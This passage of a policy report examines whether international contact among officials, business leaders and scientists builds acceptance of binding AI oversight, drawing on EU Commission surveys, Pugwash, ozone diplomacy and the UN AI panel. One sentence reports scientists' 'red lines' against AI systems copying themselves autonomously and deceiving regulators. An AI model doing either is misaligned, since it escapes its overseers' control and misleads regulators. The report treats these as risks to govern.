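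Hooghe also asked officials why they had joined the Commission. About a quarter mentioned European integration as an ideal, while 39% mentioned building a career. Others had come because their government or professional contacts had suggested it. Belief in integration therefore seems to have played some part in who joined, but a smaller one than the Commission's reputation would suggest. However, officials were often recalling decisions from decades earlier and may have misremembered their motives.

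Officials' views followed self-interest most clearly where their careers were at stake. Hooghe asked officials whether the Commission should be free of national influence in matters such as appointments. In 1996, support for this was about 1.3 points lower among officials in departments that worked mainly through benchmarking, peer pressure and other non-binding means than among their colleagues. Hooghe had expected this because these officials had career reasons to cooperate with interested parties in the member states. The gap had disappeared by 2002. By then, the Commission had begun to overhaul its personnel rules after a 1999 scandal, and many of the old career incentives no longer applied.

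The study's weakness is that it compares different people at different lengths of service. An official with 25 years' service in 1996 had joined a much smaller Community than one with five years' service, perhaps for different reasons. More than half of the officials Hooghe interviewed for the 1996 survey had left the Commission by September 2001. The study would overstate how much long service changed officials' views if the disenchanted left first, and understate it if earlier generations arrived less enthusiastic than later ones.

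### The same officials, six years apart

In *Do International Institutions Matter?*, Murdoch, Kassim and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing officials' later answers with their earlier ones. They used two large surveys of the Commission's administrative staff, from autumn 2008 (1,901 responses) and spring 2014 (2,209 responses). Because the surveys were anonymous, the team paired responses that matched exactly on age, sex, nationality, education, department and year of entry. They found 165 matches, and no one had more than one match, so each pair probably came from the same person.

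The questions were almost the same as Hooghe's, but with answers on a five-point scale. Most people's views had changed little, though on average they had shifted slightly towards the Commission. That shift alone doesn't show that working there was the cause, since everyone in Europe had also lived through a financial crisis in those years.

A reorganisation of the Commission in 2010 and 2011 provided a better test. It split several departments, separating energy from transport, climate from environment, and migration from justice, and rearranged those that dealt with foreign countries. The Commission's political leaders imposed the changes, and most staff had little say in them. The reorganisation was therefore close to a natural experiment, an event that affects some people and not others for reasons unrelated to what the researchers are studying. If steady work among the same colleagues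 builds support for an institution, breaking up departments should interrupt the process.

The two groups did move apart:

| Officials | Average change in support, 2008 to 2014 |
|---|---|
| In departments without a reorganisation | +0.161 |
| In reorganised departments | −0.163 |
| Difference | 0.324 |

The difference is about 35% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual changes varied, and is unlikely to be due to chance. The method, difference-in-differences, deals with selection well because it compares each official with their own baseline. Lasting influences such as a federal upbringing therefore cancel out, as does anything that affected all staff equally, such as the financial crisis.

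New managers had no such effect. Officials whose department had changed leaders moved only 0.1 points less towards the Commission than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Commission rotates senior managers regularly, and Murdoch and colleagues suggest that people are not unsettled by changes they expect.

The effect was strongest among women, with a difference of 0.622, and among people who had joined after age 30, with a difference of 0.408. It was smaller and not statistically significant among men and people who had joined younger. Murdoch and colleagues interpret the age result to mean that people who join young hold the Commission's outlook more firmly, so a reorganisation doesn't change it. That would fit Hooghe's findings. But these groups are small, since only about 40 of the 165 officials went through a reorganisation and only about 40 were women.

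Murdoch and colleagues conclude, with qualifications, that international institutions shape their staff's values. That seems right, but their clearest finding was a loss of support after a shock. The gain among undisturbed officials, 0.161 points, was only borderline statistically significant. Anger at the Commission could also explain the loss, since many staff saw the splits as hostile and the survey asked, in effect, whether their employer should govern Europe. An official who is still angry about what the Commission did to her department may give a less supportive answer without having changed her mind about international authority in general.

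The matching may also have exaggerated the effect. Staff from reorganised departments made up 26% of the matched group, compared with 17% of the full survey. If unhappy officials were especially keen to fill in the second questionnaire, the average loss would look larger than it was. Murdoch and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as a possible upper limit. They also say that surveys can't show whether officials truly took on new values or only added them to their old ones while they worked there.

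The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. In Murdoch and colleagues' survey, undisturbed officials moved by about 4% of the length of the scale in five and a half years. Hooghe's estimates imply that, over the same length of time, senior officials as a whole moved by about 1% and those who joined young by about 7%. These are modest changes for people who work inside the institution every day, and a researcher who meets foreign colleagues at two conferences a year would probably change less.

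Stability seems to matter as well as time. American and Chinese AI researchers have had little stability lately, as the NeurIPS sanctions dispute and the US order on Anthropic's models showed. The Commission evidence suggests that sudden breaks like these can undo some of the goodwill that contact has built.

### Leaders who would have to live with the rules

Even if an international AI body persuaded all its employees to support it, the companies and governments it inspects might feel no differently. The views of leaders outside international institutions are a better guide to what those companies and governments would think.

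Between October 2017 and August 2019, the Legitimacy in Global Governance programme (LegGov), run by three Swedish universities, surveyed 860 leaders in business, research, politics, government, the media and civil society. They came from Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa and the United States, with a further group who worked for global organisations. Scholte, Tallberg and Verhaegen report the main results in *Elite attitudes toward global governance*. The team filled quotas for each country and profession instead of sampling at random, so the results may not hold for leaders in general.

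Business leaders and researchers are the two groups most relevant to AI, and they gave strikingly similar answers.

| Average answer | Business | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in global politics (0 to 3) | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Feeling close to the world (0 to 3) | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Number of policy areas, out of ten, best decided globally | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Number best decided by a group of neighbouring countries | 2.1 | 1.8 |
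| Direct experience of 14 global bodies (0 to 3) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Confidence in ten global bodies (0 to 3) | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Confidence in the national government and parliament (0 to 3) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Researchers were more interested in global politics but no more confident in the bodies that conduct it. An average confidence score of 1.7 lies between "not very much confidence" and "quite a lot". Both groups wanted to move about five of the ten policy areas above the national level. These figures don't support the common picture of scientists as internationalist and companies as self-interested, at least for attitudes to global bodies in general.

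The survey also allows a rough comparison of people with international and domestic jobs. Researchers with international jobs felt slightly closer to the world than those with domestic jobs, at 2.0 against 1.8. The gap was widest among journalists, at 2.5 against 1.7. Business leaders averaged 2.0 whether or not they dealt with foreign matters. This is slight evidence that doing business abroad changes a person's outlook less than some other kinds of international work do, though selection could explain the differences among researchers and journalists.

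The leaders who worked for global organisations had the strongest cross-border professional ties. Their average confidence in global bodies was 1.8, no higher than that of leaders in Germany and Brazil. On average, they thought 3.8 of the ten policy areas belonged at the global level and the same number at the national level. German leaders, most of whom worked in Germany, assigned more areas to the global level, an average of 4.4. Scholte and colleagues conclude that people who belong to a global organisation don't necessarily want global rules much more than others do.

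Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg (2021), in *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance*, used the same survey to ask what did go with confidence. They looked at three very different bodies: the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble and attaches conditions, the UN's climate convention, and the UN Security Council. They took confidence as a sign of legitimacy, the belief that a body has a right to rule and uses it properly. They then compared four possible explanations:

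- Leaders might judge a body by how democratic, effective and fair they find it.
- They might ask what their own country gets out of it or how much influence it has there.
- They might have a global outlook, either feeling close to the world or wanting to solve problems at world level.
- They might transfer their feelings about politics at home to institutions abroad.

Satisfaction with how a body works was the most consistent predictor of leaders' confidence in it. Leaders who found a body effective and fair had more confidence in it in all three cases, and satisfaction with how democratic it was mattered for the climate convention and the Security Council. For the IMF, fairness made by far the greatest difference. With everything else at its average, predicted confidence on a scale from 0 to 3 rose from 0.8 among leaders completely dissatisfied with the IMF's fairness to 2.5 among those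 completely satisfied. The same change in satisfaction with its effectiveness raised predicted confidence only from 1.3 to 1.8.

Leaders who felt close to the whole world did not have significantly more confidence in the Security Council, the IMF or the climate convention than equally satisfied leaders who didn't. Confidence in all three bodies was related to how much leaders thought their own country benefited, but not to perceived influence over the bodies' decisions. Leaders who trusted their national institutions more also tended to have more confidence in the IMF and the climate convention.

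These results are a problem for the idea that contact creates global-minded people who then welcome global authority. Even if contact did create such people, the results suggest they would still examine who runs an AI inspectorate and whether it treats everyone alike. A global outlook may still matter, though, for two reasons. People who already trust an institution tend to judge its procedures favorably, so part of the link between satisfaction and confidence may exist because confidence raises satisfaction. A global outlook could also make people more satisfied, in which case holding satisfaction constant would hide part of the outlook's effect.

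Confidence in an international body also depended on what the body does. Verhaegen and colleagues found that business leaders had significantly more confidence in the IMF than the other professions did, and were the only group that didn't rate the climate convention highest. Economic ties may therefore make a company's leaders more sympathetic to an authority that keeps markets stable, but not to one that restricts their products.

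### What changes when a body can give orders

People may have confidence in an existing institution without being willing to accept binding power. A leader may admire the climate convention partly because it rarely forces anyone to act. Researchers can test how people respond to real authority by varying how much power an institution has in an experiment.

In *Cosmopolitan Identity, Authority, and Domestic Support of International Organizations*, Schlipphak, Schäfer and Treib asked citizens of six EU countries to rate imaginary international organisations with randomly varied features. They expected more authority to attract people with a strong cosmopolitan identity, meaning a sense of belonging to humanity as a whole, and to put off those who felt more rooted in one place. *How citizens identities shape their support for international organizations*, SciPod's plain-language account of the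 research, reports that people's reactions did depend significantly on how cosmopolitan they felt.

The difference from the LegGov results may come from who took part and what they had to judge. Leaders know more about real institutions and can assess how they work. Ordinary citizens judging an invented organisation have less information, so they may rely on a general sense of identity instead. Alternatively, a global outlook may matter mainly when people are deciding whether to hand over new powers. If so, it would matter more for AI than the LegGov survey suggests, because a binding AI authority would be new.

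The experiment supports only part of the hopeful argument. The researchers could randomly vary an organisation's powers, but not whether a person had a cosmopolitan identity. People may get that identity from parents, school or temperament, long before they have a foreign colleague. If binding authority appeals to some of the public and repels others, a campaign for an AI inspectorate could also strengthen both support and opposition without winning a majority.

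Giving international institutions strong powers doesn't always reduce support for them. Verhaegen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013), in which the public preferred climate agreements with lower costs, a fairer division of the burden and tougher sanctions. People may reasonably think that a costly promise is worth making only if others have to keep it too. A company worried about less careful foreign rivals could take the same view without being cosmopolitan.

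The politicians who decide whether to obey international law may also differ in their attitudes to it. *Due Deference* (2017) criticises earlier explanations of compliance for focusing on outside conditions and neglecting how much decision makers vary in their belief that international law is legitimate. It proposes cosmopolitan identity as part of the explanation. This applies to the fifth step of acceptance, obeying an unwelcome decision, where a general liking for cooperation may not be enough.

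### Businessmen abroad

*American Business and Public Policy* (1963), by Raymond Bauer, Ithiel de Sola Pool and Lewis Anthony Dexter, is the classic study of foreign contact and business opinion. It draws on interviews with about 900 heads of American firms in 1954, when Congress was debating tariffs. What a firm made predicted its head's views on tariffs well among executives who had travelled little, but much less well among those who had travelled a lot.

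Bauer, Pool and Dexter concluded that travel drew executives away from the immediate interest of their own firm and towards a broader view of what American trade policy should be. It didn't simply turn protectionists into free-traders. If the same holds for AI, an executive who has spent years dealing with foreign governments may come to accept a rule that costs the company money. But an executive who judges rules by the national interest could just as easily oppose letting foreign inspectors into an American or Chinese laboratory.

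Nobody sent these men abroad at random, which weakens the evidence. The heads of large firms had more reason to travel and often more reason to think about the economy as a whole. Also, Congress set tariffs, so accepting a lower one didn't require these men to obey anyone outside the United States.

In *International Organizations and Business Elites' Attitudes towards International Climate Norms*, Roy and Dellmuth (2025) proposed to survey leaders of about 5,000 Indian companies in farming, mining and transport, and to ask whether they had dealt with international organisations on climate matters in the previous year. They expected leaders with such contact to be more willing to accept the standards of the 2015 Paris climate agreement, because the contact would expose them to information and persuasion. They expected a stronger effect among leaders who also took part in private or mixed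 public-private bodies, where executives meet more of their peers.

Business leaders know that they are supposed to care about the climate, so they may give polite answers to direct questions. To get past these, Roy and Dellmuth also plan to have them choose between pairs of policies that differ in several ways at once. One policy might make practices legally binding and cost the company 1% of its profits each year, while the other might have no legal consequences but cost more later. The policies would also differ in who recommends them, such as the UN climate convention or a business association. The choices could show that a leader who praises cutting emissions picks a policy to do so only when it is free, which a simple opinion question would miss.

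This design would be well suited to measuring the difference between a favourable opinion and a willingness to pay for a binding rule, but less suited to showing that contact causes that willingness. Roy and Dellmuth planned to vary the policies at random, but the leaders would still have chosen whether to deal with international organisations. To check for selection, the researchers intended to use companies' past environmental scores, reasoning that firms with good records might be more likely to take part. But those scores describe the company, and a leader who had worried about the climate for years could run a firm with a poor score.

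## When scientists' international networks have moved governments

A government can agree to a common authority even if most of its country's researchers and business leaders don't strongly want one. Sometimes a few dozen experts in different countries have been enough, because they agreed with each other and advised the right officials. The best-known account of how this happens is Haas (1992), *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject.

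### How advice becomes policy

Haas calls such a group an epistemic community. Its members are recognised experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, values that make them want to solve it, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they are working towards. A whole profession, such as economics, doesn't qualify, because its members want different things. A lobby doesn't qualify either, because its members share interests but not an understanding of causes. Haas argues that an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined its understanding of causes, while a lobby would carry on.

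Experts gain influence when governments are uncertain. A minister facing an unfamiliar technical problem may not know which outcome would be good for the country, let alone how to achieve it, and an accident or a failed policy can make that ignorance obvious. The experts she consults explain what is causing the problem, which rules out some options and may change her idea of the national interest. If ministers elsewhere hear the same explanation from the same network, their governments already agree on much when they start negotiating. Some of the experts then take jobs in ministries and international secretariats, where they build their views into routines that can last after they leave.

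With AI, the sequence might start with a serious accident involving an advanced model. Officials in Washington and Beijing would each call in scientists who had spent years comparing evidence with one another, and some of those scientists would later run a joint inspection office.

Haas sets demanding tests for the account. Researchers have to identify the members, establish what they believed, trace their advice to particular decisions and look for other explanations. They should also compare countries where the experts were active with countries where they weren't. It would count against the account if both groups of countries adopted the same policy at the same time, if officials had made up their minds before they asked for advice, or if the policy collapsed once the advisers left. Haas accepts that officials sometimes want advice only to justify a decision or to have someone to blame,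 and that the distribution of power between states limits what experts can achieve.

*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013) points out that most later research consists of single case studies, usually of scientists. Historians have more reason to write about advice that worked than about advice that governments ignored, so the successes probably look more typical than they are.

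### Pugwash and arms control

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. This was the first of a regular series of meetings where Soviet and American experts could talk without committing their governments.

The United States and the Soviet Union had long disagreed over how to detect secret underground nuclear tests, since the Soviet Union regarded foreign inspectors as spies. At a Pugwash conference in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors that would need few human visits. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three of them on Soviet territory, along with two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The 1963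 test ban treaty did not cover underground tests, so it needed no inspectors.

Scientists had more success with missile defences. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits an American epistemic community with a key role in creating the shared understanding behind nuclear arms control. Its members, at places such as Harvard, MIT and the RAND Corporation, argued that missile defences would make both the United States and the Soviet Union less safe, because each would build more missiles to get through the other's defences. Several of them took posts under President Kennedy. Soviet leaders at first found the argument absurd. When the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin answered that defence was moral and attack immoral. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited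 such defences.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista traces how the argument reached Moscow. American scientists presented it at Pugwash meetings from 1964 on, and Soviet physicists who heard it there took it to their own officials. He also explains why a small network could have so much influence in a closed state. Very few people could reach the Soviet leadership, but an adviser who did could change policy quickly because the leader had no parliament to persuade.

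Hard bargaining explains the timing about as well as the scientists' influence does. In June 1968, days after the US Senate had voted to fund a missile-defence system, the Soviet foreign minister announced that Moscow was ready to discuss limits. The Soviet Union had good reason to fear a race against a richer opponent with better electronics. Satellites also let each side count the other's launchers, which removed the old quarrel over inspectors. The scientists may have given Soviet leaders the reasoning that made a limit acceptable, but those leaders might have wanted one anyway.

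The role of cross-border ties is smaller still, because the community Adler describes was American. Its members worked out their ideas at home and persuaded their own government, and Pugwash then helped spread those ideas. The treaty also fell far short of binding international oversight, because each country checked compliance with its own satellites, and a joint commission could discuss complaints but not rule on them. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States used its right to withdraw in 2002.

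A better example of scientists opening a state to foreign monitoring comes from 1986, when American seismologists, working with an environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, set up instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who knew the Americans and advised Mikhail Gorbachev, had argued for the project in Moscow. Earlier Soviet leaders had refused such access for decades, but Gorbachev had already stopped testing and wanted the world to believe it.

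Pugwash scientists came closest to binding oversight in their work on chemical weapons. In *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Trapp (2012) describes workshops from 1974 onwards where negotiators and experts could work on issues that weren't yet ready for formal talks. They visited chemical plants in West Germany, the United States and Sweden to see what inspecting one would involve. The convention that states adopted in 1992 has its own inspectorate, for which Trapp later worked. States reached agreement only after 18 years and the end of the Cold War, and Trapp also considers the chemical industry's support critical.

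### Ozone

Scientists had a more convincing success with ozone. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed the damage, and governments had no settled view of the threat. Haas expects experts to matter most in this situation.

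In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, although scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic loss. In 1990 they agreed to end the use of these CFCs. The protocol provides for regular scientific assessments, so experts kept their influence after the original advisers had moved on. Haas mentions that atmospheric scientists employed by a company stuck to their findings even though these conflicted with its immediate economic needs, which is good evidence that a shared standard of proof can outweigh loyalty to an employer.

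Low costs probably helped a great deal. Rich countries could replace most CFCs fairly cheaply and expected far fewer skin cancers as a result, and the largest American producer stood to sell the substitutes.

The British case shows how hard it is to separate this explanation from Haas's. British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone loss, yet their government was among the most reluctant in Europe to make deep cuts in CFCs. Haas's account can explain this if those scientists had less access to policymakers than their American colleagues did, but so can Britain's profitable CFC exports.

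Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), objects that the evidence was compatible with several policies, and gives much of the credit to the intermediaries who framed it for negotiators. Ozone was an easier case than AI on any of these explanations, because the damage threatened every country and no government expected CFCs to give it a military advantage.

### Where networks failed

In October 1914, 93 German scholars, scientists and artists published an appeal "To the Civilised World". They denied that Germany had caused the war, wrongly invaded Belgium or mistreated Belgian civilians. German troops had in fact killed thousands of those civilians. The signatories included some of the best-connected scientists in Europe, among them the physicist Max Planck and the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who had campaigned for a world language. When the physician Georg Nicolai wrote a reply calling for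 European unity, only three others signed it, one of them Albert Einstein.

The scholars' shared standards of evidence failed first. The signatories vouched for events in Belgium that they had not investigated, and some later admitted that they had signed without reading the text. Foreign colleagues remembered this, and the main new international council of scientists excluded Germany until 1926. The case does not contradict Haas, because these scholars had no common policy with their colleagues abroad and so never formed an epistemic community. But their appeal counts against the looser belief that years of working with foreigners will by themselves weaken loyalty to one's own state.

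Many of the physicists who had built the American bomb wanted an international authority over atomic energy, and J. Robert Oppenheimer was the leading scientist behind the plan that the US State Department published in March 1946. Under the plan, an international agency would own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself, because the planners doubted that inspectors alone could catch a country determined to cheat. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented a revised version to the United Nations in June, added punishments that no great power could veto.

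The Soviet government wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before any controls began, while the American plan let the United States keep them until the controls were working. Neither government gave way, but the scientists did not cause the deadlock. That September, a UN technical committee that included Soviet members reported unanimously that it had found no scientific reason to think effective control impossible.

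The sequence failed at the access step, because scientists who favoured the plan had access to the government in Washington but not in Moscow. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and the Soviet physicists best placed to advise him were working on it. Better access might not have helped, because leaders seek advice when they are uncertain, and Stalin already knew that he wanted a bomb.

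Scientists persuaded the United States, but not the Soviet Union, to abandon biological weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson helped convince the Nixon administration to give up the American programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons, then within about two years created a vast secret programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist with an international reputation and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had urged the leadership to apply the new genetics to weapons. The episode fits Haas's sequence uncomfortably well. Soviet leaders feared that they had fallen behind in a field they didn't understand, a respected expert told them what to do, and the resulting organisation outlived him. The network between biologists in the two countries broke down because they had no common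 purpose, even though they worked in the same science.

Foreign colleagues failed to expose the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Meselson found this plausible after discussing the outbreak with Soviet doctors in the 1980s. This contact between scientists made the false story easier to believe. Meselson later led a team that showed on site that the anthrax had travelled through the air, but only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The convention had no inspectors, and a government that suspected a violation could do little more than complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

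### AI scientists as advisers

AI scientists have built several international networks since 2023, and many of them belong to more than one. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the field's most cited researchers, helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, contributed to the Singapore Consensus, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. Cross expects a cohesive network to have more influence, so this overlap may increase the scientists' influence. But officials who read similar warnings from all four are not getting four independent opinions.

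The International Dialogues bring together a small group of senior scientists, mainly from China and Western countries. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, summarise two of their statements. At Ditchley in England, the scientists called for coordinated global action, and in Beijing they set out "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves autonomously and deceiving regulators. In Venice in September 2024, they asked for an international body to ensure that states adopt minimum safety measures, such as registering advanced models. This comes close to requesting binding oversight, though without penalties.

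Governments have taken up related ideas. The United States and China signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, held official talks in Geneva and agreed that AI should not control decisions about nuclear weapons. The dialogues' influence on these efforts is unproven by Haas's standards. Siddiqui and colleagues believe that the dialogues helped, but they don't trace any particular decision to the dialogues, and Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises them.

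Their main study suggests that one condition for influence partly exists. They compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies, and found at least moderate overlap on every major risk except privacy. But they finished the analysis in June 2024, before a new US administration revoked the presidential order that supplied much of the American evidence. The red lines are not part of any treaty.

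The Singapore Consensus set out priorities for AI safety research but did not call for binding rules. It came from an April 2025 meeting of about 100 people from 11 countries, including staff of American frontier developers and Chinese universities. They grouped the priorities under assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of systems already in use, and favoured problems on which even rivals could gain from working together. Singapore's government backed the meeting, but the document contained nothing for governments to ratify or enforce.

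Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 summit in Britain. Ninety-six experts wrote the first full edition, with advisers nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. The report summarises evidence and leaves policy choices to governments. The United States declined to back the second edition in February 2026.

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, considers the report the best available synthesis of evidence, but argues that nobody has a proper process for finding out what AI scientists agree on about policy. Bommasani wants the NeurIPS conference to create one, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). IPCC scientists try to reach agreement through discussion, and when they can't, they state how uncertain they are and record the dissent. The conference's sanctions dispute with China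 in March 2026 makes NeurIPS look less suitable as neutral ground than when Bommasani wrote. The IPCC's record is also mixed. Its work informed the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified the protocol.

These networks have shaped law most clearly in the EU. Bengio chaired one of the expert groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. This seems to follow Haas's sequence, since officials were unsure how to regulate a new technology and experts wrote part of the answer. However, the EU had already passed the Act, so the experts influenced the content of a binding rule but not the decision to adopt one.

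### The UN panel

The UN's panel has members from many more countries, but the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) bars it from prescribing policy. The Secretary-General recommended the members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to AP (2026). The members include two Americans, both from universities, and two Chinese experts.

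The US government opposed even this panel. The UN General Assembly had created it without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States demanded a vote on the list of members and lost 117 to 2. It called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). An American diplomat told the Assembly that "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence. The panel has no authority over AI, so the United States was presumably objecting to what it might lead to.

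The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its central warning, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, was that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do, and that clear evidence of harm may arrive too late to act on. Members included only findings with broad scientific support, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). They urged governments to cooperate more and invest in technical expertise, which is a much weaker request than asking for inspectors.

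Governments do face the uncertainty that Haas describes. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* cites the panel's finding that most countries, even advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. But the same report put 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China. These two governments, whose consent matters most, can consult many experts at home, including those at frontier developers, while the governments that most need the panel have few such developers to regulate.

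Governments may also want something different from the panel. Before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI, in Geneva that July, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. China had already asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for 134 developing countries, argues that such bodies need both scientific independence and political legitimacy, and decline without a balance between them. The panel may lose governments' support if it concentrates on safety, but concentrating on capacity-building to keep that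 support may leave it with little to say about oversight.

Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that the Geneva meeting ended with a call for an inclusive and collaborative system of AI governance. The meeting created no new duties. The UN then launched a commission on AI with heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and China's ZTE. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported critics' complaints that the commission had no academic or civil-society members. The commission's task is to widen access to AI and build trust in it, not to regulate it.

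By November the panel had become a subject of diplomatic rivalry. A UN committee voted 79 to 57 for a Russian draft resolution supporting the panel and the Global Dialogue, with China, India and Brazil in favour. The United States voted against it, as did the EU and Britain, which had welcomed the panel in February. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the EU accused the drafters of trying to influence a separate UN process, and that Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to procedure. The draft covers only non-military AI. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), a Russian report, adds that UN discussion of rules for AI weapons had just been delayed to 2028.

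## What AI researchers and laboratory staff say they would accept

The scientists who advise governments on AI are few and unusually interested in policy. International oversight would also depend on thousands of other researchers and engineers, who would have to show inspectors their work, or at least not hide it. Hardly anyone has asked them directly what they would accept. The best survey is from 2019 and is mainly about trust, and much of the later evidence comes from petitions.

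### Trust in 2019

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 answered at least some questions. Respondents rated how much they would trust an organisation to act in the public's interest if it could strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI. The possible ratings were 0 (no trust at all), 1 (not too much), 2 (a fair amount) and 3 (a great deal).

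| Organisation | All respondents | First degree in the US | First degree in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific associations | 2.12 | 1.92 | 2.21 |
| An intergovernmental research body like CERN | 2.08 | 2.13 | 2.09 |
| European Union | 1.98 | 1.64 | 2.06 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.73 | 1.85 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.81 |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.41 | 1.71 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
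| Military of the country where they work | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Tencent | 0.69 | 0.54 | 1.59 |
| Alibaba | 0.57 | 0.41 | 1.31 |
| Baidu | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Chinese government | 0.38 | 0.14 | 1.30 |

Each person rated only five organisations, so each average in the last two columns comes from just 12 to 32 people, and small differences between those averages mean little. The contrast with the American public is more reliable. In a 2018 survey, the public gave the UN 1.06 and the US military 1.56, while AI researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73.

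Graduates of American and Chinese universities trusted the UN about equally but differed in how much they trusted technology companies. Graduates of American universities gave Chinese companies an average trust score of 0.46 and Western companies 1.16, while graduates of Chinese universities gave them 1.29 and 1.56 respectively. Working in the same field as engineers at Chinese companies such as Baidu, and reading their papers, had evidently not led the graduates of American universities to trust those companies.

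One likely reason is that researchers can judge a colleague's ability from a paper, but can't tell from it who controls the colleague's employer. Respondents trusted the Chinese government less than any company on the list, and many may have doubted that Tencent could refuse the government's orders. Foreign ownership can't be the whole explanation, though, because Facebook scored only 0.58.

The survey also provides a rough test of whether moving abroad changes respondents' trust in organisations. Zhang and colleagues used a regression to separate the effect of the country where people took their first degree from that of the country where they worked. People with first degrees from the United States trusted organisations about 0.36 points less on average than those with first degrees from China. The difference between working in the United States and working in China was 0.005 points. This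 gives no sign that the country of work affects trust, but the test is weak because very few respondents worked in China and the measure combined trust in every organisation, from the UN to Alibaba.

The type of employer also made little difference. Academics gave the UN a score of 1.77, and people in industry gave it 1.66. However, academics were more likely than others to reply, and the survey took place before most staff at today's frontier developers had joined.

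### Trusting the UN and letting it in

The UN's score of 1.74 doesn't show that researchers would accept UN inspectors. The question didn't mention the things that would make inspection unwelcome, such as an official reading a laboratory's training records or delaying a release by six months. A researcher could trust the UN's motives and still think it incompetent to judge a model. Scientific associations and a body like CERN, the European physics laboratory, received the two highest scores. Part of their appeal, as with the climate convention, may be that they don't normally give orders.

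Two other items in the survey came closer to measuring whether respondents would accept binding limits. Respondents rated the importance of developing treaties against the misuse of lethal autonomous weapons at 2.47 out of 3, with almost no difference between academics and industry. But 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on such weapons, so a treaty would mostly have restricted work they already opposed.

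The other question Zhang and colleagues asked about respondents' own work was whether research institutions should seriously discuss the ethics of publishing potentially harmful work before releasing it, and 59% agreed. Respondents who knew more about AI safety, or wanted it to have a higher priority, were more likely to agree. This links views about risk to support for a real constraint, although a researcher's own institution would apply it, with no foreign official involved.

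### What later surveys asked

Later surveys have asked about speed, regulation and risk, but not whether researchers would accept a foreign or international authority. The largest, by University College London, surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 40% disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed. Those who disagreed may still oppose legal limits, so this result doesn't show support for a slowdown treaty. More than half saw more benefits than risks in AI, and 9% saw more risks than benefits.

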